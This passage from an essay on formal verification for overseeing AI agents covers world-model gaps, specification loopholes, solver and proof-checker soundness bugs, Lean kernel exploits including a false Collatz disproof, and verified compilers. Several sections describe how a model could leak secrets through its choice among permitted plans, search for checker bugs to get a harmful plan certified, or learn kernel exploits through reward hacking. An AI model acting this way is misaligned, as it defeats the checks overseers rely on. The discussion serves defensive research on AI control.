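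A list of permitted changes also works only for changes that the world model represents. Suppose the friends have a group fare that requires four travellers, and cancelling one seat raises the price for the other three. If the model omits group fares, the solver can still prove that the plan changes only one seat. Effects on other organizations' systems are even harder to rule out. An agent's ordinary requests might trigger an unknown fault in another company's server, and a specification that excluded this would have to describe every system the agent could reach.

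The same difficulty arises in a dispute about machines that synthesize DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems for biochemical design to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that such a proof would require simulating a virus over several years in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also considers the idea far beyond current science and points out that biologists don't know what much of human RNA does.

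A commenter on Dickson's essay called this objection a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. They do, but they also give the example of a system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a bound, and Dickson's objection applies to that system. The narrower proposal is much more practical because the machine only has to compare each order with a list, but it offers no protection against unlisted pathogens.

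### A world model that is wrong

Suppose a specification requires that no customer receive the same refund twice. The agent plans to call the refund tool and retry if it returns an error. According to the tool's contract, an error means that no money has moved, so the solver proves that the plan is safe. Then a payment goes through, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The tool returns an error, the agent retries, and the customer receives the refund twice.

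*The limits of correctness* (Smith, 1985) discusses a much more dangerous case. In October 1960, an early-warning radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack when it had detected the rising moon. A proof that the software matched its designers' model would not have helped, because the designers had not considered the moon. Smith argues more generally that a correctness proof relates a program to a model, while the program acts on the world. Every model must omit something, and no proof covers the relation between the model and the world.

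The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). People can prove things about a program as a mathematical object, he argued, but a running program is a physical process, and only experience can show how it will behave. Many computer scientists replied that they had never claimed otherwise. An overseer can accept Fetzer's point and list the computer in the trusted base. For agents, the tools are probably a bigger worry than the hardware, because they often belong to other companies that can change them without notice.

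A correct proof may cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021 with verified onboard software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, but by one estimate programming errors account for only a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave four fifths of it. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a given machine is the one described in a proof. An agent's overseer can make sure that a proof is about the actual plan by computing the formula from the plan itself, as Necula did for machine code. The overseer can't do the same for a tool that runs on someone else's server. Ammann lists this problem among those her programme still has to solve.

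Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The most useful is that a model can include uncertainty. It can list everything a person or a tool might do, and the verifier can check every possibility, so the model doesn't have to predict which one will happen. In the refund example, the contract could state that after an error the money may or may not have moved. The solver would then find the run with two refunds, and the agent would have to look up the payment before trying again. Assuming less makes the guarantee stronger, but it also makes the verifier reject more plans, including some that would have been harmless.

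A model's uncertainty can also be expressed as a number. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is 98% for 20 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The bound holds only if ε is right for the steps the agent actually takes. A planner that searches a fare table for the cheapest route will tend to pick a fare that is too low because a digit is missing, so the average error rate in the table may be far below the error rate in the plan.

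Another, less convincing reply is that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous would need to make reliable plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI only needs a good model of one way to cause harm, while the overseer needs a model that covers all of them. The AI's knowledge may also exist only inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps in the refund case, because an engineer who reads "an error means that no money has moved" can object before the agent pays anyone. The same belief would be hard to find inside a neural network.

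A proof does not always require a detailed simulation, as some of Dickson's examples suggest. A physicist can prove that a swinging pendulum never rises above its starting height without calculating its path, because its energy cannot increase. Similarly, if an agent's account contains £500 and the bank allows no overdraft, the agent cannot lose more than £500 from it, however customers behave. Engineers can often design a system so that a simple fact like this limits the damage. They still have to assume that the bank will refuse overdrafts, but that is much easier to check than a model of every customer.

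### A concept with no agreed definition

An airline tells its agent not to mislead customers. A passenger is entitled to a refund of £200, and the agent offers a £250 voucher instead. It truthfully says that the voucher is worth more than the refund, but doesn't mention that the voucher expires in a month. Some people would call this misleading, while others would say that the passenger should have read the terms. A formula has to give one answer, so whoever writes it decides a question on which reasonable people disagree.

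Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that "harm" has the same problem, since people disagree about whether borderline cases count. One option is to specify a proxy, a measurable condition that usually goes with the concept. The airline might require every voucher offer to include the expiry date. It is easy to prove that an agent follows this rule, but an agent that does better when customers choose vouchers could follow it and still put the date at the end of a long message. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI system is good at planning.

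Another option is to keep the logical rule but use a neural network to judge which messages are misleading. The rule would forbid the agent to send any message that the network labels misleading, and a certificate could prove that the plan runs the network on every message before sending it. This can catch cases that no simple proxy would, but people then have to trust the network's labels. An agent that tries many wordings may find one that misleads the customer and still passes the check.

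AI can also help people find where they disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to generate cases on which two candidate specifications give different answers. The voucher offer would be such a case for an airline choosing between "make no false statement" and "mention every important condition". Someone still has to choose between the specifications, and for decisions that affect the public, Ammann's programme treats that choice partly as a political question about whose preferences count.

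### Many plans satisfy the same specification

Suppose an agent has to rebook passengers after a storm cancels their flight. The rules require each new itinerary to arrive by the following evening, cost at most £300 and use an approved carrier. Forty itineraries might qualify for a given passenger. One model picks the quickest, while another picks one with a particular carrier, perhaps because its training rewarded this. Both can supply a valid certificate, because both choices follow the rules. Over thousands of bookings, the second model sends a great deal of business to one company.

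A certificate applies to a plan regardless of why the model chose it. Dalrymple and colleagues present this as a strength, because their approach works even if nobody understands the AI or how its developers built it. They are right where the specification rules out the harm, since a model with bad intentions must pass the same test as any other. But when several plans satisfy the specification, the model's intentions determine which one it chooses.

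A specification can leave an agent more choice than is apparent. If eight seats on a flight are equally good, the agent's choice of seat can carry three bits of information, because 2³ is 8. A hundred such bookings could carry 300 bits, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key to anyone who sees the seat assignments. This would require a model with access to the key and a goal of leaking it, but a certificate for each booking would not prevent the leak.

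The overseer can narrow the choice of plans by adding an objective, such as the lowest price, and asking for a certificate that no plan is cheaper. This brings back the problem with proxies, because the cheapest itinerary may leave at four in the morning and involve two connections. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to optimize further. But if one plan can fully satisfy a specification, many others usually can too. Narrowing the specification leaves less to the model but makes any flaws in the specification matter more.

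For some tasks, an overseer can limit the model's influence over which acceptable plan is chosen. A trusted program could list all the acceptable itineraries and choose one at random, which would remove that influence entirely. This wouldn't work if the model supplied the list, because it could selectively leave out acceptable itineraries. The overseer could also write rules that apply across many plans, such as a limit on the share of bookings that go to any one carrier.

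### What undecidability rules out

Some critics cite Rice's theorem (1953) as evidence that nobody can verify AI. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The same limit applies to agents if their plans can contain arbitrary programs. Take any program *M* that makes no tool calls, and consider the plan "run *M*, and when it finishes, cancel a partly flown trip". This plan breaks the airline's rule exactly when *M* finishes. An algorithm that could correctly check every plan against this rule could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

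This rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every plan, but it's still possible to prove properties of a particular plan, even one that can run forever, as the invariant for the queue of bookings shows. The overseer can also restrict what plans may contain. If a plan has no loops and uses only true/false variables and linear inequalities, a solver can in principle always reach an answer. Or the overseer can demand a proof with every plan, as Necula's receiver did with code, so that the checker never has to decide whether an arbitrary plan is safe.

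Undecidability means that, for plans of unrestricted form, no sound proof system can certify every safe plan. If one could, an algorithm could decide whether any given plan is safe by simulating its runs while searching through all possible proofs. A harmful plan would eventually do harm in the simulation, and the search would eventually find a proof for a safe one, but undecidability rules out such an algorithm. This probably matters little to an airline, which has little use for a plan whose safety depends on whether an obscure program ever finishes.

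Tegmark and Omohundro draw a more ambitious conclusion from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and that a powerful AI may find it.

If a fully described finite system never violates a property, a proof of this exists, because checking every state would amount to one. That proof might be too long to write down, so a failed search for it doesn't show that a violation exists. A missing proof is even weaker evidence of a violation when the specification consists of axioms about the world, because many imaginary worlds also satisfy them. For example, if the refund tool's contract doesn't say whether money can move when the tool returns an error, "no customer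 receives two refunds" may have no proof, even though the real tool may never move money in that case. The missing proof shows only that the assumptions are too weak to rule out the harm.

### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims to have found a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because hardly any such sequence has a description much shorter than itself.

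Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as a single string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. The theorem covers any sound proof system *T* whose proofs a program can list one after another. For every sufficiently large *n*, *T* cannot prove any statement of the form

*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose *T* could prove, for arbitrarily large *n*, that some specific *x* has no description shorter than *n* bits. A program could then search the proofs in *T* until it found such a statement, and print that *x*. The program contains only a fixed search procedure and the number *n*, which takes about log *n* bits to write down, so for large *n* the program is shorter than *n* bits. The program is itself a description of *x*, so the statement *T* proved is false, which contradicts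 the assumption that *T* proves only true statements.

The theorem is correct, but its proof doesn't use the policy. *T* cannot prove the combined statement because it cannot prove *K*(*x*) > *n*, a limit Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974. It doesn't follow, as Hasan concludes, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. Suppose the policy is that refunds may not exceed £100, and a customer's message contains a million random characters. The string *x* is then extremely complex, yet *T* can prove compliance by comparing the refund with 100. *T* cannot prove that the message is random, but the overseer doesn't need to know that.

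Hasan's additional assumption, that a large share of all strings comply, doesn't make the conclusion follow. If compliance meant only that a particular bit was 0, half of all strings would comply, and each one's compliance would be provable in *T* from that bit alone. For policies about what arbitrary programs will eventually do, some compliant cases do have no proof, but this is because of Turing's result, which applies to short, simple programs as well as complex ones.

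Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. But the paper defines verification as the existence of a proof in *T*, so if a compliant output had none, there would be no proof to attach. If Hasan's conclusion were right, it would rule out certificates and every other kind of formal verification. In the refund example, the proof exists and takes one comparison, however long and random the customer's message is.

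## How often solvers and proof checkers have been wrong

A certificate lets users trust a checker instead of the solver, which helps only if checkers make fewer mistakes than solvers. Nobody knows how often either is wrong in ordinary use, because a wrong "no solution" looks just like a right one. Most of the evidence comes from deliberate searches for bugs.

### Wrong answers from solvers

When a competition accepts the answer "no solution" without a proof, a faulty solver that wrongly gives this answer can look fast, and the organizers can catch the error only if another solver finds a solution. The SAT Competition therefore came to require proofs of such answers in its main track. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues want solvers to produce proofs outside competitions too, since engineers rely on solvers to check hardware and software.

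Prover Technology, a Swedish company, verifies railway interlockings, the control systems that prevent signallers from giving two trains conflicting routes. Its solver logs a proof, which a separate program checks. The company also uses two separately written translators to turn each design into logic, so that a mistake in one should show up as a disagreement between their outputs.

SMT solvers are larger than SAT solvers because each extra type of data needs its own procedures. Most of what is known about their mistakes comes from fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes OpFuzz, a fuzzer that takes existing formulas and swaps operators for others of the same type. OpFuzz's developers spent a year testing Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, and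 reported 1,092 bugs. The solvers' developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs, of which 184 were soundness bugs, including 27 in CVC4. More than half of the confirmed bugs appeared with the solvers' default settings. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) reports another 29 critical bugs in three mature solvers.

A later search found far fewer wrong answers. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025, *Once4All*) had a language model read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate test formulas. They found 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5, of which developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. Only four were soundness bugs. The solvers may have improved, but the drop from 184 to four doesn't show how much, because the studies differ in method and effort. Sun and colleagues also stress that new features and solver-specific extensions are a source of bugs. A translator for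 agent plans is probably safer if it uses only old, heavily used features such as linear arithmetic.

The number of bugs found in a solver doesn't measure how often it is wrong in practice, because fuzzers generate formulas that no engineer would write, and a bug may never affect an ordinary query. In November 2026, Philipp reported soundness defects in five solvers. Z3, for example, gave wrong answers about the sizes of finite sets in its default configuration. None of the SMT solver defects could have affected the 3,726 queries that Philipp certified, because those queries don't use the faulty features.

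One of these defects affects requests for the cheapest solution, which a customer might make of an agent. The solver clasp, which works on logical rules, could report a solution as the cheapest when a cheaper one existed. The usual program for preparing clasp's input avoids the problem, but people who write that input by hand or with other tools could run into it and would not be able to tell from the answer alone.

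### What SMT certificates still miss

By late 2026, SMT solvers could certify only some of their answers. The solver cvc5 can write proofs in several formats, including Alethe, and the tool lean-smt can replay its proofs in Lean. But according to Philipp, existing SMT proof checkers either are unverified and skip some steps, or cover only part of what a solver does. When Philipp's extension of Z3 cannot justify a step, it marks the step as a hole, and the checkers reject any certificate whose conclusion depends on a hole.

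The extended Z3 covers only the kinds of reasoning that the 20 Rust packages in Philipp's test needed, which don't include reasoning about text or arrays. This matters for agents because their tool calls often contain text. The translator can handle a rule that two booking codes must be equal by treating each code as a single value. But if a rule requires an email address to end in the company's domain, the solver has to reason about the characters, and its answer would be uncertified.

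Certification can be fast where it works. On a laptop, certifying all 3,726 queries and validating their translation took 1,345 seconds, about 0.36 seconds per query. The original verification, without certificates, took 1,405 seconds. Most of an agent's delay would probably come from the language model, though a single hard query can take much longer than the average.

A solver can produce a valid proof for the wrong problem. The SMT solver Sundance writes proofs, but it ignored the commands that withdraw temporary assumptions. Suppose an overseer asks whether a plan can do harm when the booking is recent, withdraws that assumption, and then asks the same about old bookings. If the solver keeps both assumptions, it looks only for harmful runs in which the booking is both recent and old. No such run can exist, so the solver returns a valid proof that there is no harmful run, whatever the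 plan does. Philipp's verified checker accepted a Sundance proof of this kind because the proof was valid for the problem that Sundance had read. The remedy is again Necula's precaution of having the checker read the original input itself, including the commands.

The program verifiers that turn code into solver queries can also be wrong. The version of the Rust verifier Verus that Philipp used has three known soundness bugs in its front end. Each can lead Verus to accept a false claim even though Z3 answers its query correctly and the certificate is valid. *Soteria* relies on Dafny, another verifier of this kind, so certifying its solver's answers would not protect it against such bugs.

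Philipp's AI agents also wrote a formal description of the language from which Verus produces its queries. Four of six independent reviews rejected it, although the automatic validator had reported full success each time. In the fourth review, the reviewer found a flaw that the system's own tests had missed: two trusted programs split the same text into symbols differently, which allowed a false result to pass every check.

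### Proof sizes and checking times

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem and showed that however one divides the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups, at least one group contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The proof is almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte archive recording how they split the problem into cases, but Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to it no longer worked. Anyone who doubts a result like this may have to repeat the whole computation.

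Checking such a proof while the solver writes it avoids having to store it. *Happy Ending* (2024) did this for a theorem about points in the plane. The solver CaDiCaL sent its proof directly to cake_lpr, a formally verified checker, with little effect on running time. Szeider's later run covered 312,418 cases, and no certificate failed. But an early version of the import tool recorded the results in Lean as axioms that cannot all be true. Szeider therefore doesn't claim the theorem, and repairing the import would require solving every case again.

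Szeider also timed several checkers on certificates from another mathematical problem:

| Checker | Formally verified | 276 MB certificate | 58.7 GB certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | Yes | 0.76 seconds | Not reported |
| lrat-check | No | 2.8 seconds | 11 minutes |
| cake_lpr | Yes | 13 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Szeider's Lean import | Yes | 21 seconds | 54 minutes |

The solver took 294 minutes to produce the larger certificate, and even the slowest check took less than a fifth of that time. The lrat_isa time is for a more compact binary version of the smaller certificate. The guarantee for cake_lpr covers its machine code because a verified compiler produced it, whereas users of the Lean import must trust Lean's ordinary compiler.

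Philipp found soundness defects in three SAT proof checkers. Each accepted a "proof" that a formula had no solution when it did have one. The first, the unverified lrat-check, could accept a final step whose hints led to no contradiction. Someone had already reported this defect and proposed a fix. The second, lrat-trim, mishandled clauses that are always true. The third, drat-trim, misread certain numbers, so it checked a different formula from the one in the file.

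Neither of Philipp's two verified LRAT checkers accepted any of about 3,200 deliberately bad proofs. The drat-trim bug is harmless when drat-trim only prepares a certificate for a verified checker, as in Cruz-Filipe and colleagues' design. Speed is no longer a strong reason to use unverified checkers. On large proofs, one of Philipp's verified checkers was as fast as lrat-trim on a single processor core and about twelve times faster than lrat-check.

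### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Proof assistants have a harder task than SAT proof checkers because they accept definitions and arguments from almost any part of mathematics. Each has a kernel, a relatively small program that must approve every proof, and people have repeatedly found bugs in these kernels. In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to the way its kernel handles recursive functions. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, adds that it has had soundness bugs too.

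The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

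The proof was wrong, but it passed both checkers because of two unrelated bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains that Lean's kernel did not check part of certain data-type definitions. Bailey's checker, nanoda, did check that part but omitted a different check, and the proof exploited both gaps. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and a fix for it was available a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

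On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released it the same day. A contradiction in the kernel is as bad as one in the world model, because it lets anyone prove that any plan is safe.

Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug. But a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and these can send definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing earlier checks. They can also change what the word "theorem" does in the rest of the file. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post by two Lean users on the LessWrong forum, describes how a tool called comparator guards against this by running the untrusted file in a sandbox and exporting its definitions and proofs as data with no executable code. Comparator then compares the exported theorem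 with a trusted statement of what the proof was supposed to show, without loading the compiled version of the untrusted file.

Comparator stops some kernel bugs but not others. Patrick Hulin used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so comparator's users were safe, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The Collatz bug could get past comparator, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), because the export preserved the faulty definition.

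### The bugs that AI found next

After the Collatz bug, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six fixes that resulted. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describe two of the underlying mistakes as not known to affect soundness and a third as a possible soundness issue. The other three did affect soundness, but only one could have made comparator accept an invalid proof.

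Selsam then reported three more ways to derive a contradiction, found with OpenAI's internal models. Lean's developers released the fixes on 21 August in *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) and included them in *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) on 14 September. In one case, the result of the kernel's check of whether two expressions were equal could depend on what it had compared earlier. In another, the kernel treated a malformed expression as ordinary data instead of rejecting it. The third was a counter that could overflow and corrupt memory on computers with at least 18 gigabytes free. All three required a specially constructed input.

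Lean 4.33.1 also replaced an old version of an arithmetic library used in Lean's portable Linux releases. Bugs in the library could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Someone could have read every line of the kernel without finding these bugs, because they were in the library's code.

A proof can also bypass the kernel's check by having Lean run compiled code and accept the result as an axiom. While experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review, a security firm found a text-handling function whose compiled version did not match its logical definition. It used the mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines (Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's developers fixed a memory fault within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

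This was a fault in compiled code, and the kernel worked as designed. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and that list showed the extra one. But Szeider's method for importing SAT certificates relies on compiled code in the same way, and its experiments ran on an affected version of Lean. The fault appeared only when a program tried to read text at an extremely large position, which a checker working through a list of clauses does not need to do. An overseer who sees the extra axiom should therefore treat the compiler as part of the trusted base, but should not assume that the proof is false.

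### Whether a second checker helps

De Moura and Paulson drew different lessons from the Collatz case. Lean stores each proof as a complete object that any other program can check, and de Moura considers this one of its main strengths. To pass two independent kernels, a false proof has to exploit a bug in each, as Kumar's did. De Moura also rejects restricting which programs can run inside a Lean file, because an attacker could write the compiled file directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions itself.

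Paulson thinks that stored proofs are unnecessary. In the tradition Isabelle follows, the programming language ensures that only the kernel can create a theorem, so the system can discard each step once the kernel has checked it. Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, and Paulson compares keeping them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. On 30 July, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel.

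Events over the following weeks provide a test of that claim. The table covers the faults from this period that comparator alone would not have stopped, or that affected the official kernel's memory:

| Fault in Lean | First release with the fix | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on data types (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | A week-old version accepted the proof because of its own bug, since fixed |
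| Failure to recognize some expressions as possible propositions | 10 August | Caught |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones | 21 August | Caught both exploits |
| Malformed expression treated as data | 21 August | Accepted the false proof |
| Counter overflow | 21 August | Unaffected |

Nanoda caught errors that Lean's kernel missed, so running both programs would have given users some protection. But in those cases, a person or an AI system had already found the bug by studying the kernel. None of these accounts describes nanoda finding an error in a proof that everyone had believed. Paulson's claim can therefore still be true of how people have discovered errors, but it may be too pessimistic about what a second checker can prevent.

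The fourth fault in the table shows a weakness in de Moura's remedy. Kumar's false proof had exploited a second, unrelated bug, but this one didn't need to, because nanoda accepted the same mistake. Two programs with independent code can still share an error if their developers misunderstood the same rule. Philipp raises a similar concern about checkers written by separate AI agents, since almost all the agents used the same model.

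Paulson's remedy is to put less into the kernel. Isabelle derives recursive functions and data types from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the code that constructs them cannot produce a false theorem. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, and above all Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light. Kumar helped write Candle, works for a company that uses it, and published the Collatz "disproof" partly as publicity. Kumar therefore has an interest in the argument, although the bug was real.

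Lean's developers have begun to combine the two remedies. Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models is an additional checker that translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler constructions, much as Isabelle does. It caught both exploits of the fault involving earlier comparisons. Simplicity is even easier to achieve for SAT certificates, because an LRAT checker needs only a few rules about clauses and no data-type definitions.

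### Comparing and verifying kernels

The Lean Kernel Arena tests Lean proof checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026, it had 36 entries, including checkers written in COBOL and x86 assembly, and variants of the same program. Lean's official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Bailey's nanoda also rejected every invalid proof but declined to judge two valid ones. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six.

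The Arena also measures how long each checker takes to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which is 5.9 gigabytes when exported. The official kernel took about 34 minutes of computing time, nanoda took 16, and the fastest entry took just over one minute, so it is practical to check a proof with a second checker. But the invalid proofs in the collection mostly test for mistakes that someone has already thought of, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a checker is free of other mistakes. The official kernel got its score after months in which its developers repaired faults and added tests for them.

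A proof that a kernel is correct would be stronger evidence. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean, so that people can prove things about the checker in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib and runs 20–50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct, and the work has exposed one soundness bug.

The proof of consistency doesn't yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug. The unverified code for them is a port of the official kernel's code, so lean4lean had the same bug, and running it as a second checker would have given no protection against the Collatz exploit. De Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed the bug. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug that fooled both the official kernel and nanoda.

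### When a model searches for checker bugs

All of the kernel bugs described in detail here needed unusual, deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing ordinary Lean code would almost certainly never have met them. If agents' proofs were like ordinary mathematics, this record would be reassuring, because people have checked enormous libraries without finding a false theorem that the kernel had wrongly accepted.

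Low error rates are less reassuring when a model is trying to get a bad plan approved. If two checkers each accept one faulty proof in a million, and their mistakes are unrelated, a faulty proof chosen at random would get past both about once in a trillion attempts. But a model that searches for weaknesses doesn't choose at random, so the risk depends on whether a faulty proof that both checkers accept exists and whether the model can find it. The Collatz case shows that a person with AI assistance could find one.

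A model could learn to exploit kernel bugs in training without intending to deceive anyone in particular. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* points out that AI developers train models on Lean problems because a program can score the answers automatically. If a model earns a reward whenever the kernel accepts its proof, exploiting a kernel bug earns the same reward as solving the problem. Max, who co-wrote the post, thinks it is unclear whether some of the bugs that OpenAI reported came from deliberate searches or from models that cheated in training.

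A short exploit is easy to spot by itself but could be very hard for people to find in a long AI-written proof. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that AI generated Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

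An overseer can limit what a model can try. In *Soteria*, the model writes only the flowchart. If the solver also produced an LRAT certificate, the model could influence the certificate only through its plan. A model that writes its own Lean proof has far more freedom, because it can use every feature the kernel supports, including the data types behind several of the 2026 bugs. The solver's certificate is also much simpler, consisting mostly of numbers, though drat-trim's misreading shows that a checker can still mishandle them.

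The same models can also help defenders. Selsam's searches led to repairs and new tests within weeks, and the developers now update the version of nanoda behind comparator's public website every day. These repairs protect only users who keep their software current. Defenders also have to find a bug before someone else exploits it. The fix for the Collatz bug took one hour, but it began only after Gopinathan reported the bug.

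Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of an important result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds a flaw. Max expects this to happen. Both expect more soundness bugs, but Thomas thinks experts would expose such a proof sooner, because Lean gives them many ways to inspect it. For example, if they write the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. An agent's overseer would need to run inspections like this automatically before each plan is carried out, because a payment may be impossible to reverse by the time an expert has looked at the proof.

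## What verified compilers show

Compilers translate source code into instructions that a processor can run. Nobody can check a long translation by reading it, and one mistake can mean that what engineers proved about the source code no longer holds for the compiled program. Anyone who relies on a compiler is therefore in much the same position as someone overseeing an AI agent. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the first proof of a compiler's correctness dates from 1967 and covered only arithmetic expressions. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues built and proved correct in Rocq, handles most of the C language. People have used and tested it for long enough to show where a system with a machine-checked proof still fails.

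### One proof for every program

The theorem about CompCert concerns what can be observed from outside a program when it runs. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* defines a program's behaviour as its sequence of inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array. *S* is the source program, *T* is the compiled program, and *S* ⇓ *B* means that *S* can show behaviour *B*.

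It would be too strict to require that *S* and *T* have exactly the same behaviours. The C language leaves the order of some calculations open, and the compiler has to pick one. A compiler may also delete a division whose result the program never uses, and if that was a division by zero, *T* no longer crashes where *S* did. Leroy therefore requires only that if *S* cannot go wrong, *T* does nothing that *S* could not have done. In symbols, the theorem for a compiler Comp is:

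*for all S and T, if* Comp(*S*) = OK(*T*) *and S is safe, then for every B, T* ⇓ *B implies S* ⇓ *B.*

Leroy calls this property semantic preservation. The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so CompCert's developers use testing to check whether it can compile the programs people need. The theorem also doesn't cover source programs that can have undefined behavior.

Leroy points out that if engineers have proved that every behaviour of *S* meets some requirement, every behaviour of *T* meets it too. They can choose the requirement long after the compiler's proof is finished.

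CompCert compiles a program in stages, each of which translates it into a slightly lower-level language. The developers could prove each stage separately because if two neighbouring stages preserve behaviour, so does their combination. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version still took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

### Checking each translation instead

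Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed a different approach in 1998, which they called translation validation. It leaves the compiler unproved. After each compilation, a separate program called a validator compares *S* with *T*, and the user discards *T* unless the validator confirms that it preserves the behaviour of *S*. In 2000, Necula applied the idea to the optimizations in GCC, a widely used C compiler not designed with proof in mind.

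A validator checks a translation without needing a certificate, so it must determine whether the translation is correct from the two programs alone. No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs, which means a validator will sometimes reject a good translation. It can also contain bugs. Leroy's remedy is to prove the validator correct, meaning that it accepts a translation *T* only if *T* preserves the behaviour of the source program *S*.

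An unproved compiler followed by a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler. Leroy shows this by wrapping the two programs in a third, which runs the compiler, passes the result to the validator and reports an error if the validator rejects it. The wrapper returns *T* only when the validator has accepted it, so the wrapper satisfies the theorem above whatever the compiler does. Proving the validator instead of the compiler saves work when the validator is smaller and simpler.

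### An untrusted allocator with a proved validator

CompCert uses both methods. Its developers proved most stages directly but left the register allocator unproved. A processor does arithmetic in small stores called registers. It has only a few dozen of them, while a program may have hundreds of variables, so the allocator decides which variable occupies which register at each point in the program. Good allocators use elaborate heuristics that would be laborious to prove correct. Rideau and Leroy's *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (2010) describes a proved validator that checks the allocator's result instead.

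Suppose a program calculates a customer's refund from a fare, a fee and a tax. These amounts start in registers r1, r2 and r3, and the program must leave the refund in r1.

| Source program | Correct allocation | Faulty allocation |
|---|---|---|
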